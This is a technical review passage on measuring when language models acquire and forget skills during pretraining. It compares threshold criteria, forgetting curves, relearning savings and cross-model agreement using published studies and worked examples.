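The losses also tend to recur from run to run, with a correlation of 0.79 for forgettability. The runs started from different weights and presented the text in different orders, so the text a model trained on just before a loss can't be the usual cause. The best explanation seems to be the one Chang, Tu and Bergen argue for, that the models go through similar changes in how they process text.

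They also warn that surprisal can rise on some sentences even as a model's predictions improve overall. A model that learns how often "States" follows "United" will give less probability to "Airlines" there, so its surprisal rises on a sentence about the airline. A loss of knowledge is easier to interpret on a test with only one correct answer.

### Skills that models gained and lost

RoBERTa's score on the reasoning test Antonym Negation rose, fell and then rose again, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the model did not store this knowledge stably. If a skill counts as learned when the model first reaches the threshold, RoBERTa would have learned this one during the early rise, whereas a requirement that the score stay above the threshold would move the date to the late recovery, or rule out learning altogether if the final score was too low.

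*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that in Pythia-70M, the highest induction score of any attention head jumped to 0.93 at about 2.1 billion training tokens but had fallen to 0.36 at 67 billion. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which helps the model copy repeated text.

Howe describes this as a late loss, but 67 billion tokens is only about step 32,000 of Pythia's 143,000, so the score could still have recovered or fallen further. It was also still far above the roughly 0.02 that Pythia models had before the jump. The skill would count as lost at that checkpoint under a pass mark of 0.5, but not under one of 0.3. A weaker head also doesn't prove that the model copies less well, because several heads might contribute to copying.

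A model can learn and forget facts throughout a training run. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that its model acquired factual knowledge within the first 20,000 steps and then kept learning and forgetting facts, with the highest percentage learned in the last 20,000 steps.

Researchers can describe knowledge that is gained and then lost by reporting the peak score as well as the final one. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) does this for models that match images with text. It defines peak gain as the best score minus the score before fine-tuning, and post-peak forgetting as the best score minus the score of the checkpoint chosen for use. In one run on bird photographs, the model's ability to match unfamiliar species to descriptions that omitted their names peaked around epoch 20. That ability had declined by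 epoch 60, when the model was best at matching the training species to their names.

Post-peak forgetting separates a skill that a model lost from one it never had, which a final score can't do. But it can't be negative, because the best score is at least as high as any other, so noise between checkpoints alone will produce some apparent forgetting. A researcher should check that the decline is larger than noise would produce.

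### How facts fade between exposures

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies how models gain and lose facts. The researchers wrote passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data while continuing to pretrain partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, others appeared ten times in identical form, and others appeared ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances. After every step, the researchers measured the log probability of the key phrase in test sentences.

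The log probability of a fact jumped after each appearance in training, then declined until the next as the model partly forgot it. The model can state the fact only once enough of these small gains have accumulated.

They measured forgetting as the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last appearance:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell(t_{\text{pre}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_{\text{pre}})}$$

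Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the key phrase, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the last step before the model first trained on the passage. $R$ is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has gone. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Chang, Park and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic, and it implies that most of the forgetting happens early. If the formula holds from one step after the peak until nothing remains at step $\tau$, half of the gain is lost by step $\sqrt{\tau}$. With $\tau = 10{,}000$, half is lost after 100 steps and three quarters after 1,000. A researcher using checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would miss most of such a gain unless the fact happened to appear shortly before a checkpoint.

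Identical repetition gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the gain faded faster. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the decay constant $a$ for exact sentences was 0.25 after identical repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, the improvements from the two methods were similar.

If a fact's appearances in training are so far apart that the model loses each gain before the fact appears again, the gains can't accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending fitted lines, so its exact value is uncertain, but it plausibly explains why models struggle with rare facts.

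When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the threshold, or predicted point of total loss, came dozens of times sooner. Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with small batches, so faster forgetting may have contributed to its slow and unsteady progress on facts, but the models and training methods are too different to be sure.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found similar fading with real documents in a follow-up study, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing some of the text with chosen documents, and compared the result with Ai2's official run, which used the same seed and otherwise identical data. They also paired each inserted document with a similar one left out by coin flip, because training on some physics papers, for example, can make others easier to predict.

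Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training. The true share is probably lower, because the first checkpoint after each insertion came 495 updates later on average, when some of the effect had already faded. Yet at the final checkpoint, the effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared. A researcher with only the finished model would see little sign that the early documents once had a much larger effect.

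### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A model that stops giving the right answer may no longer contain the information, or it may contain it but fail to use it for that question. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that many drops in score after training on a new task happen because the model fails to use knowledge it still has. In their account, the first few updates on the new task disrupt how the model applies its knowledge to the old one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at a single point in training can't show whether knowledge has been erased or is only hidden, which matters for dating when a model learned something.

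A more sensitive score can detect traces of a fact that a model seems to have lost. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about earlier facts. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact, but the log probability of a sentence stating the fact had kept a median of 69% of its original gain. Over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, which suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones.

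O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because it rests on one sentence per fact and they didn't show that the model could recover the answers. Some of the remaining gain could also come from the later training, which used sentences in the same format. Comparing the taught facts with similar facts the model never trained on would show how much of the gain did.

### Relearning as a test

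Another test is to teach the model the lost knowledge again and measure how long it takes to relearn it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect known as savings. If a model relearns a fact faster than it learns a comparable new one, the earlier training must still affect the model.

Relearning speed must be compared with the speed of learning new material, because networks can also get better at learning in general. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network needed less retraining each time it returned to an old task, but it also learned most new tasks faster over time. Fast relearning alone would therefore not prove that any particular knowledge had survived.

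Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made the comparison in an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using invented facts with eight possible answers each. One version of the model learned the correct answers, another learned wrong answers, and a control version was trained on the same names and answers without the links between them. Zhou then trained all three on a stream of other facts before teaching them the correct answers.

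The version that had once learned a fact improved faster than the control, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats in the log odds of the correct answer over the early updates. The version with the wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. Zhou estimates that the earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed to restore a fact by about 18%.

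The facts were only partly forgotten, however. Before relearning, the first version still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats over the control. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for this advantage, but the adjustment may depend on extrapolation. When Zhou tried to remove the advantage by training harder on wrong answers, it shrank to about 0.09 nats, but only because both versions had stopped working properly.

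*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete loss in speech-recognition models trained on one language and then switched to another. In one example, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% after 4,000 updates on French, compared with 25.4% when the researchers gave the decoder shuffled input instead of the real audio. Across the experiments, the models still relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it.

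The surviving traces were mostly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced those layers with ones from a model without the early training, much or all of the advantage disappeared. Savings can therefore come from low-level features that make a language easier to learn again, even if the model has lost the language itself. Savings show that the loss was incomplete, but not that the original knowledge is intact but inaccessible.

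All these relearning experiments switched the models to different material, whereas ordinary pretraining keeps drawing on much the same mixture of text. To run a similar test during ordinary pretraining, a researcher could split a matched set of invented facts in half and insert one half early in the run. Once the model scores no better on those facts than on the other half, the researcher would teach the two halves to separate copies of the same checkpoint. If the model learns the early half faster, some trace of it survived. If it learns both at the same speed, a trace may still exist in a form that doesn't speed up relearning, but the test hasn't found one.

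## What happens when the criteria disagree?

Different criteria can give different answers about when a model learned a skill, even from the same learning curve, and about which of two models learned it first. Suppose two models take the same two-choice test at eight checkpoints. Chance accuracy is 50%, and a reference model scores 92%.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
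|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 50% | 62% | 55% | 68% | 76% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Weaker model | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 54% | 55% | 56% |

Six criteria give these dates:

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| First score of at least 60% | step 2,000 | never |
| 60% held for three checkpoints | step 8,000 | never |
| 90% of the model's own best score | step 16,000 | step 2,000 |
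| 90% of the model's own gain over chance | step 32,000 | step 8,000 |
| 80% held for three checkpoints | never | never |
| 90% of the reference model's score | never | never |

The stronger model's 62% at step 2,000 looks like luck, because its next score is 55%. Requiring three passes in a row rules it out, but the same requirement is harsh when the threshold is 80%. The model's last three scores are 81%, 79% and 80%, so it fails by one point. A threshold of 79% would have put learning at step 32,000.

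The weaker model never scores above 56%, where chance is 50%, yet it learns the skill first under both relative rules. If the threshold is 90% of a model's best score, the weaker model must score only 50.4%. If the threshold is 90% of a model's best gain over chance, the weaker model must score 55.4%, but it still reaches that score in a quarter of the steps the stronger model takes to reach its own threshold. Requiring a best score clearly above chance would exclude the weaker model on a test of 100 questions, but not on one of 1,000, where 56% is clearly above chance.

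A fixed threshold can't reverse the order of the models in this way. The stronger model scores at least as well as the weaker one at every checkpoint, so wherever the weaker model meets a fixed threshold, the stronger one does too. This also holds for sustained crossings. Different fixed thresholds can give different orders only when the models' curves cross, in which case one model may reach low thresholds first and the other high ones. Relative thresholds can reverse the order even when the curves never cross.

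### Nine models and 91 tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show the same disagreement in real models. They tested their implicit curriculum hypothesis, which predicts that composite skills emerge no earlier than their parts, that different models acquire skills in a similar order, and that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves.

The paper describes nine models from four families: OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo 3 with 7 billion, Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion, and two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. The LLM360 models are Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training, or 300 billion for Pythia. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens,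 but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart.

The 91 tasks include 53 simple ones, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a capital city and doing arithmetic. The other 38 chain simple operations. One is to write the "-ing" form of a verb in uppercase, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". An answer had to match the correct one exactly.

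Copying emerged first, followed by many simple string operations, extracting facts from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, then multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. How well the models agreed on the order depended on the definition of emergence, as the rank correlations between pairs of models show:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
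|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark of 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Fixed mark of 80%, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For some pairs of models, whether they share any order depends on the rule. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B is 0.72 with the 50% mark, but with half of the best score it is 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

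These averages cover the 36 pairs among nine models. The main text instead reports a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs, because its table includes a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B. The task counts are also inconsistent, with 93 to 107 tasks in the pairwise comparisons but 91 in the description. The gap between fixed and relative marks is much too large for these inconsistencies to explain.

The 45-pair table uses an 80% mark but doesn't require models to hold it, and its correlations for the original nine models average 0.82. The drop from 0.86 to 0.79 therefore seems to come about equally from raising the mark and from requiring models to hold it for three checkpoints.

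### Do composite skills come after their parts?

Liu, Sun and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three before both. They list only 38 composites and don't explain the figure of 76, so it is unclear what each case represents.

If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, with no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases. The actual count is much higher, but two features of the method raise it. A composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts as in order, and ties are common with so few checkpoints. A composite that never emerges also counts as in order, because the researchers place it after everything else.

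The second feature could matter a lot. A separate analysis, which excluded tasks whose scores barely changed, included only 26 of the 38 composites. Most of the excluded tasks involved spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on those throughout. If the 12 missing composites make up the same share of the 76 cases as they do of the 38 composites, 24 of the 54 successes were automatic, and the composites that models could learn came after their parts in 30 cases out of 52. That is 58%, which is still well above a third but less impressive than 71%.

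All three composites that were learned before both of their parts involve finding a first letter. A plausible reason is that the composite is easier than its parts. A model asked for the first letter of an English word's French translation can often succeed without knowing the translation by giving the first letter of the English word, since many such pairs share it. The simple first-letter task also takes a whole sentence as input in the published example, whereas the composites take a word.

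The order of parts and wholes also depends on giving them comparable marks. In *From Copying to Composition*, each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as one for "big" and one for "many", shows three of the four possible combinations, and asks for the fourth. The paper dates each part of this skill separately in OLMo 2 7B:

| Behaviour | Mark | Date in billions of tokens | 95% interval |
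|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the made-up word | 85% | 11 | 10–12 |
| Give the first ending correctly | 70% | 76 | 66–88 |
| Write combinations shown in the prompt | 50% | 224 | 143–293 |
| Give the second ending correctly | 70% | 338 | 254–480 |
| Choose the missing combination from four options | 25% | 1,464 | 1,270–1,675 |
| Write the missing combination | 15% | 3,586 | 3,286–4,020 |

The thresholds differ between behaviours, but the difference strengthens the conclusion. The missing combination has the lowest thresholds and still comes last, so using a 50% threshold for every behaviour could only have widened the gap between writing a shown combination and writing the missing one.

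In another version of the task, which used short codes instead of word endings, the order was reversed. The model wrote the missing combination at 131 billion tokens and the ones shown in the prompt only at 815 billion. The paper concludes that the order is established only for word endings. The unequal thresholds may partly explain the reversal, because here they favour the missing combination, which had to reach only 15%, while a shown one had to reach 50%. Dating both at 50% would show whether the reversal is real.

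### Do relative marks reward weak models?

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds produce less agreement because they depend on each model's maximum score. A weak model may reach its threshold early without being good at the task, as the weaker model did in the example above. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion, but this can't happen under their definition, because every model reaches any share of its own best score.

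The correlations they publish for individual pairs allow a rough test. The Pythia models are the oldest in the study and trained on the fewest tokens, so they are probably among the weakest. If weak models cause the problem, agreement should fall most between a Pythia model and one from another family, and much less between two strong models. Averaging the published values within groups gives:

| Pairs of models | Fixed 50% | Half of best | Fixed 80%, held for three | 80% of best |
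|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Pythia (3 pairs) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| One Pythia, one other (18) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Neither Pythia (15) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 7B (3 of the 15) | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Mixed pairs do lose the most agreement, which supports the explanation. But average agreement falls nearly as much for pairs without a Pythia model, from 0.90 to 0.58, when the mark changes from 50% to half of the best score. It falls from 0.89 to 0.64 even among the three larger OLMo models, which are presumably some of the strongest. Weak models therefore seem to be only part of the explanation.

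The models in the mixed pairs also differ in training length, not only in strength. Pythia's best scores come from 300 billion tokens of training, while the other models trained on up to a trillion. In the shorter run, tasks that were still improving get earlier dates relative to tasks that had levelled off, which changes the order. Cutting all the runs off at 300 billion tokens would separate this effect from the effect of a weaker model.

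Leaving out OLMo 2 13B raises the average for half of the best score only from 0.53 to 0.57. Liu, Sun and colleagues warn that this model's curves are somewhat unstable, and a single spike can set a model's best score, so the model could also have lowered the averages.

### Does a shared order mean shared timing?

Another possibility is that fixed marks make models look more alike than they are, because they mix the timing of learning with the difficulty of the task. Suppose that every task follows the same curve $g(t)$, which rises from 0 to 1, but that each task $j$ has its own ceiling $M_j$:

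$$s_j(t) = M_j\, g(t)$$

Suppose a model's score on task $j$ is $M_j g(t)$, where $M_j$ is its ceiling on that task and $g(t)$ is the same for every task. The model reaches a fixed mark $\theta$ when $g(t) = \theta / M_j$, so tasks with high ceilings get early dates and tasks with ceilings below $\theta$ get none. It reaches a share $\alpha$ of its best score when $g(t) = \alpha$, which happens at the same time for every task. If two models find the same tasks hard, a fixed mark will therefore give almost the same order for both. Under a relative mark all the tasks tie, so their order depends on noise, even if neither model is weak.

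Real tasks aren't this uniform, since a model can learn copying long before translation. But the example shows that a high correlation under fixed thresholds doesn't by itself prove that models learn at similar times. Some of the correlation could arise because the same tasks are hard for different models, which a researcher could measure on the finished models without testing any checkpoints.

Tying unlearned tasks for last place, as Liu, Sun and colleagues do, has a similar effect. If both models fail the same share $u$ of the tasks and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders, with no other ties, their rank correlation is about

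$$\rho = \frac{3u}{3u + (1-u)^2}$$

With 13% of the tasks unlearned, the share that the 12 barely changed composites would make up, the correlation is already 0.34. It rises to 0.65 with 30% unlearned and to 0.86 with 50%, the same as the average for the fixed 50% mark. The real models surely have more in common than the tasks they fail to learn, but we can't tell how much more from the averages.

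Relative marks instead give these tasks arbitrary dates. A single lucky answer out of 178 can determine the date. If a model never gets any right, half of its best score is zero, so the rule, taken literally, dates the task to the first checkpoint. Both problems would add disagreement even between strong models.

Small tests add to the disagreement, especially under relative rules, where a lucky answer can change the pass mark as well as the score. Of the 48 simple tasks with published sizes, 18 have 20 questions or fewer. One has only five, so each answer is worth 20 percentage points.

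Infrequent checkpoints affect both kinds of rule, because more than 90 tasks have to share about 20 possible dates. They could still harm relative marks more if the dates those marks give are closer together, as in the example with identical curves. A small fluctuation would then change a task's rank a lot.

An earlier study suggests that relative marks can give a consistent order under better conditions. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of sentences. They dated each set to the step at which a model's smoothed accuracy reached 90% of its final level, and left out the 32 sets that at least one model had not learned above chance. The average correlation between models was 0.74. The models shared an architecture and training data and probably ended at similar levels,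 so the result fits the weak-model explanation. It also fits the other explanations, because the study had frequent checkpoints and ranked no unlearned tasks.

Some of that agreement may be an artefact. Chance was 50%, so any set that finished below 55.6% had a mark below chance. If the same sets finished low in every model, they would get early dates in every model, and the order of learning would look similar across models.

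A more decisive test would give both models the same amount of training and use only tasks that both eventually do well, with enough questions. If the models then agreed about as well on relative marks as on fixed ones, failed tasks and low ceilings would explain most of the gap. If the correlation stayed near 0.5, the models would rank tasks similarly by difficulty but differ in when they approach their own best performance on each.

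### Choosing a criterion

Disagreement between criteria often means that they answer different questions, so the question should determine the choice:

| Question | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| When does learning start? | The lower confidence bound rises above chance |
| When can a user rely on the model? | A high fixed mark, held for a stated amount of training |
| Do models reach competence in the same order? | The same fixed marks for every model, with unlearned tasks reported separately |
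| When does further training stop helping? | A share of the gain over chance, after the curve has levelled off |
| Has the model caught up with another one? | A stated margin around the other model's score |

*Logic Before Language* (2026) shows how a fixed threshold can conflate how soon a model becomes capable with how quickly it approaches its own final level. It compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that follows a first stage on symbolic material. The model that started with logical derivations was the first to reach 80% accuracy, and it also finished highest, averaging 87.4% over 17 tasks. Ordinary pretraining finished at 77.3%. A model that finishes below a threshold may never reach it, however quickly it approaches its own final level. Reaching 80% first is therefore good evidence that the logic stage produces a capable model sooner, but not that it makes the model approach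 its final level faster. Comparing when each model achieves a given share of its own total gain would address that question.

Whether a model counts as having learned a skill can depend as much on the test sentences as on the threshold. To compare their models with children, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned when accuracy exceeded 55%. By this rule, 46 of the 48 models learned verb agreement first in simple sentences, then in questions, then in sentences with relative clauses, the same order as children. But in many test sentences the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so a model can answer correctly by matching the verb to that noun. On the relative-clause sentences in which the two nouns differed in number, the models never rose above chance. A criterion based on these harder sentences would therefore count the third skill as never learned, whereas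 average accuracy counted it as learned last.

Researchers should choose the criterion before they look at the curves. Six defensible rules give answers ranging from step 2,000 to never, so a researcher who chooses afterwards could easily pick the one that supports a favourite conclusion. A rule chosen in advance can still turn out to be a bad one, as Howe found when a late outlier broke the definition chosen for Pythia, but the researcher can then report both the original and the revised rule and explain the change.

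### Reporting more than one date

A researcher who can't defend a single threshold can report when the model first crosses each one. The stronger model in the opening example first crosses any threshold above 50% and up to 62% at step 2,000, up to 68% at step 8,000, up to 76% at step 16,000 and up to 81% at step 32,000. The model never reaches a higher threshold. This report takes one line and lets readers apply their own standard. It also shows where the date is sensitive to the threshold. For example, raising the threshold from 62% to 63% moves the date from step 2,000 to step 8,000.

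Some animal studies also report results under several criteria. *Answering hastily retards learning*, a study of 22 rats, uses a criterion of 80% correct responses in its main analysis. Its supporting figures repeat the comparison between response time and the number of sessions needed to learn, using criteria of 70, 80 and 90%, so readers can check whether the relationship depends on the criterion.

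Changing the criterion doesn't always move every date in the same direction. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects’ strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, dated learning in 28 rats that had to discover which lever gave a reward and then adapt to a new rule. They compared the original experimenters' criterion with one based on the estimated probability that a rat was following the correct rule:

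| Rule | Original criterion | Strategy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 89 trials | 59 trials |
| Second rule | 224 trials | 272 trials |

Under the new criterion, the first rule counts as learned earlier and the second later. The second rule took longer than the first under both criteria, 2.5 times as long under the old one and 4.6 times as long under the new. A researcher could therefore be confident about the order but not about how much harder the second rule was. The same check would be useful for language models, where a claim that facts take several times as long to learn as grammar could easily depend on the criterion.

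Each date should also come with an interval. *From Copying to Composition* refits its curves on 300 random resamples of the questions and uses the middle 95% of the resulting dates as the interval. When a fitted curve never reaches the mark, the paper calls the result censored and reports how often this happens. Three of the six behaviours in Pythia 1.4B were censored in 77 to 100% of the resamples, so the paper gives no date for them. Reporting the censoring rate is more informative than ranking these behaviours last, because it separates a skill the model clearly didn't reach from one it might have reached.

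These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from the training seed or the noise between checkpoints. They may understate even that uncertainty. On a new set of items, OLMo 2 7B crossed chance on the four-choice test at 1,790 billion tokens, outside the original interval of 1,270 to 1,675 billion, though the second date is also uncertain. Censoring can also bias an interval, because it excludes resamples that never cross the mark. On the test of writing the missing combination, 8% of the resamples for OLMo 2 13B were censored. The estimated date of 8.4 trillion tokens is a forecast that depends on the shape of the fitted curve, since the model trained on only 5 trillion.

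### Comparing whole curves

Some questions don't need a date. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, wanted to know whether different models learn grammar in the same order. They recorded each checkpoint's accuracy on all 67 BLiMP tests as one list of numbers:

$$v(t) = \big(a_1(t), a_2(t), \dots, a_{67}(t)\big)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on test $j$ at time $t$. They then calculated the correlation between two models' lists, which is high when the models are relatively strong and weak on the same tests.

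Larger models learn faster, so comparing models of different sizes at the same training step would be misleading. Choshen and colleagues instead matched models of two sizes by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The correlation between the two GPT-2 models was above 0.9. They also compared the smaller model's whole run with fixed checkpoints of the larger one. The similarity peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy, then fell. This suggests that both models follow much the same path at different speeds.

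The result did not hold when Choshen and colleagues compared the small GPT-2 with 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four using counts from a body of text. Those models were not most similar to the GPT-2 when their average accuracies matched. Changing the training text also changed the neural models' profiles more than changing the random seed did, although this effect shrank as training continued.

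Correlating two models' score profiles at the same average accuracy requires no pass mark and no rule for skills a model hasn't learned. If the profiles were identical at every level of average accuracy, and scores only rose, both models would reach any fixed mark on the tests in the same order. But if some tests are easy and others hard for all models from early in training, the profiles will correlate strongly at every stage, even if the later gains come in different orders. Correlating the gains between two stages instead of the scores would be a stricter test of shared learning.

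Whole learning curves also contain information that acquisition times leave out. Evanson and colleagues distinguish sequential learning, in which a model masters one skill before it starts on the next, from parallel learning, in which it starts all of them together and improves at different speeds. Both can produce the same acquisition times at a given threshold. Evanson and colleagues divided the 64 sets of sentences that their models learned into early, middle and late groups, and found that 95% of the sets in all three were already improving within the first 300 steps. Acquisition times alone could have suggested that the models began learning the late skills only after mastering the early ones.

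Liu, Sun and colleagues' third prediction is also about whole curves. They represented each task by a vector, the average of a model's activations over prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The predictions matched the shape of the real curves well, with an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error in accuracy rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points, so composites seem to share something that their parts don't capture.

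Predicting the shape of a curve is easier than predicting a date. The $R^2$ is a squared correlation, which ignores errors in the overall level, so a predicted curve that is 20 points too low throughout can still score a perfect 1. The average error was 19.5 points for Pythia 410M, despite an $R^2$ of 0.68, and 6.8 points for OLMo 2 7B. On a slowly rising curve, even the smaller error could shift the predicted date at which a model reaches 50% by several checkpoints.
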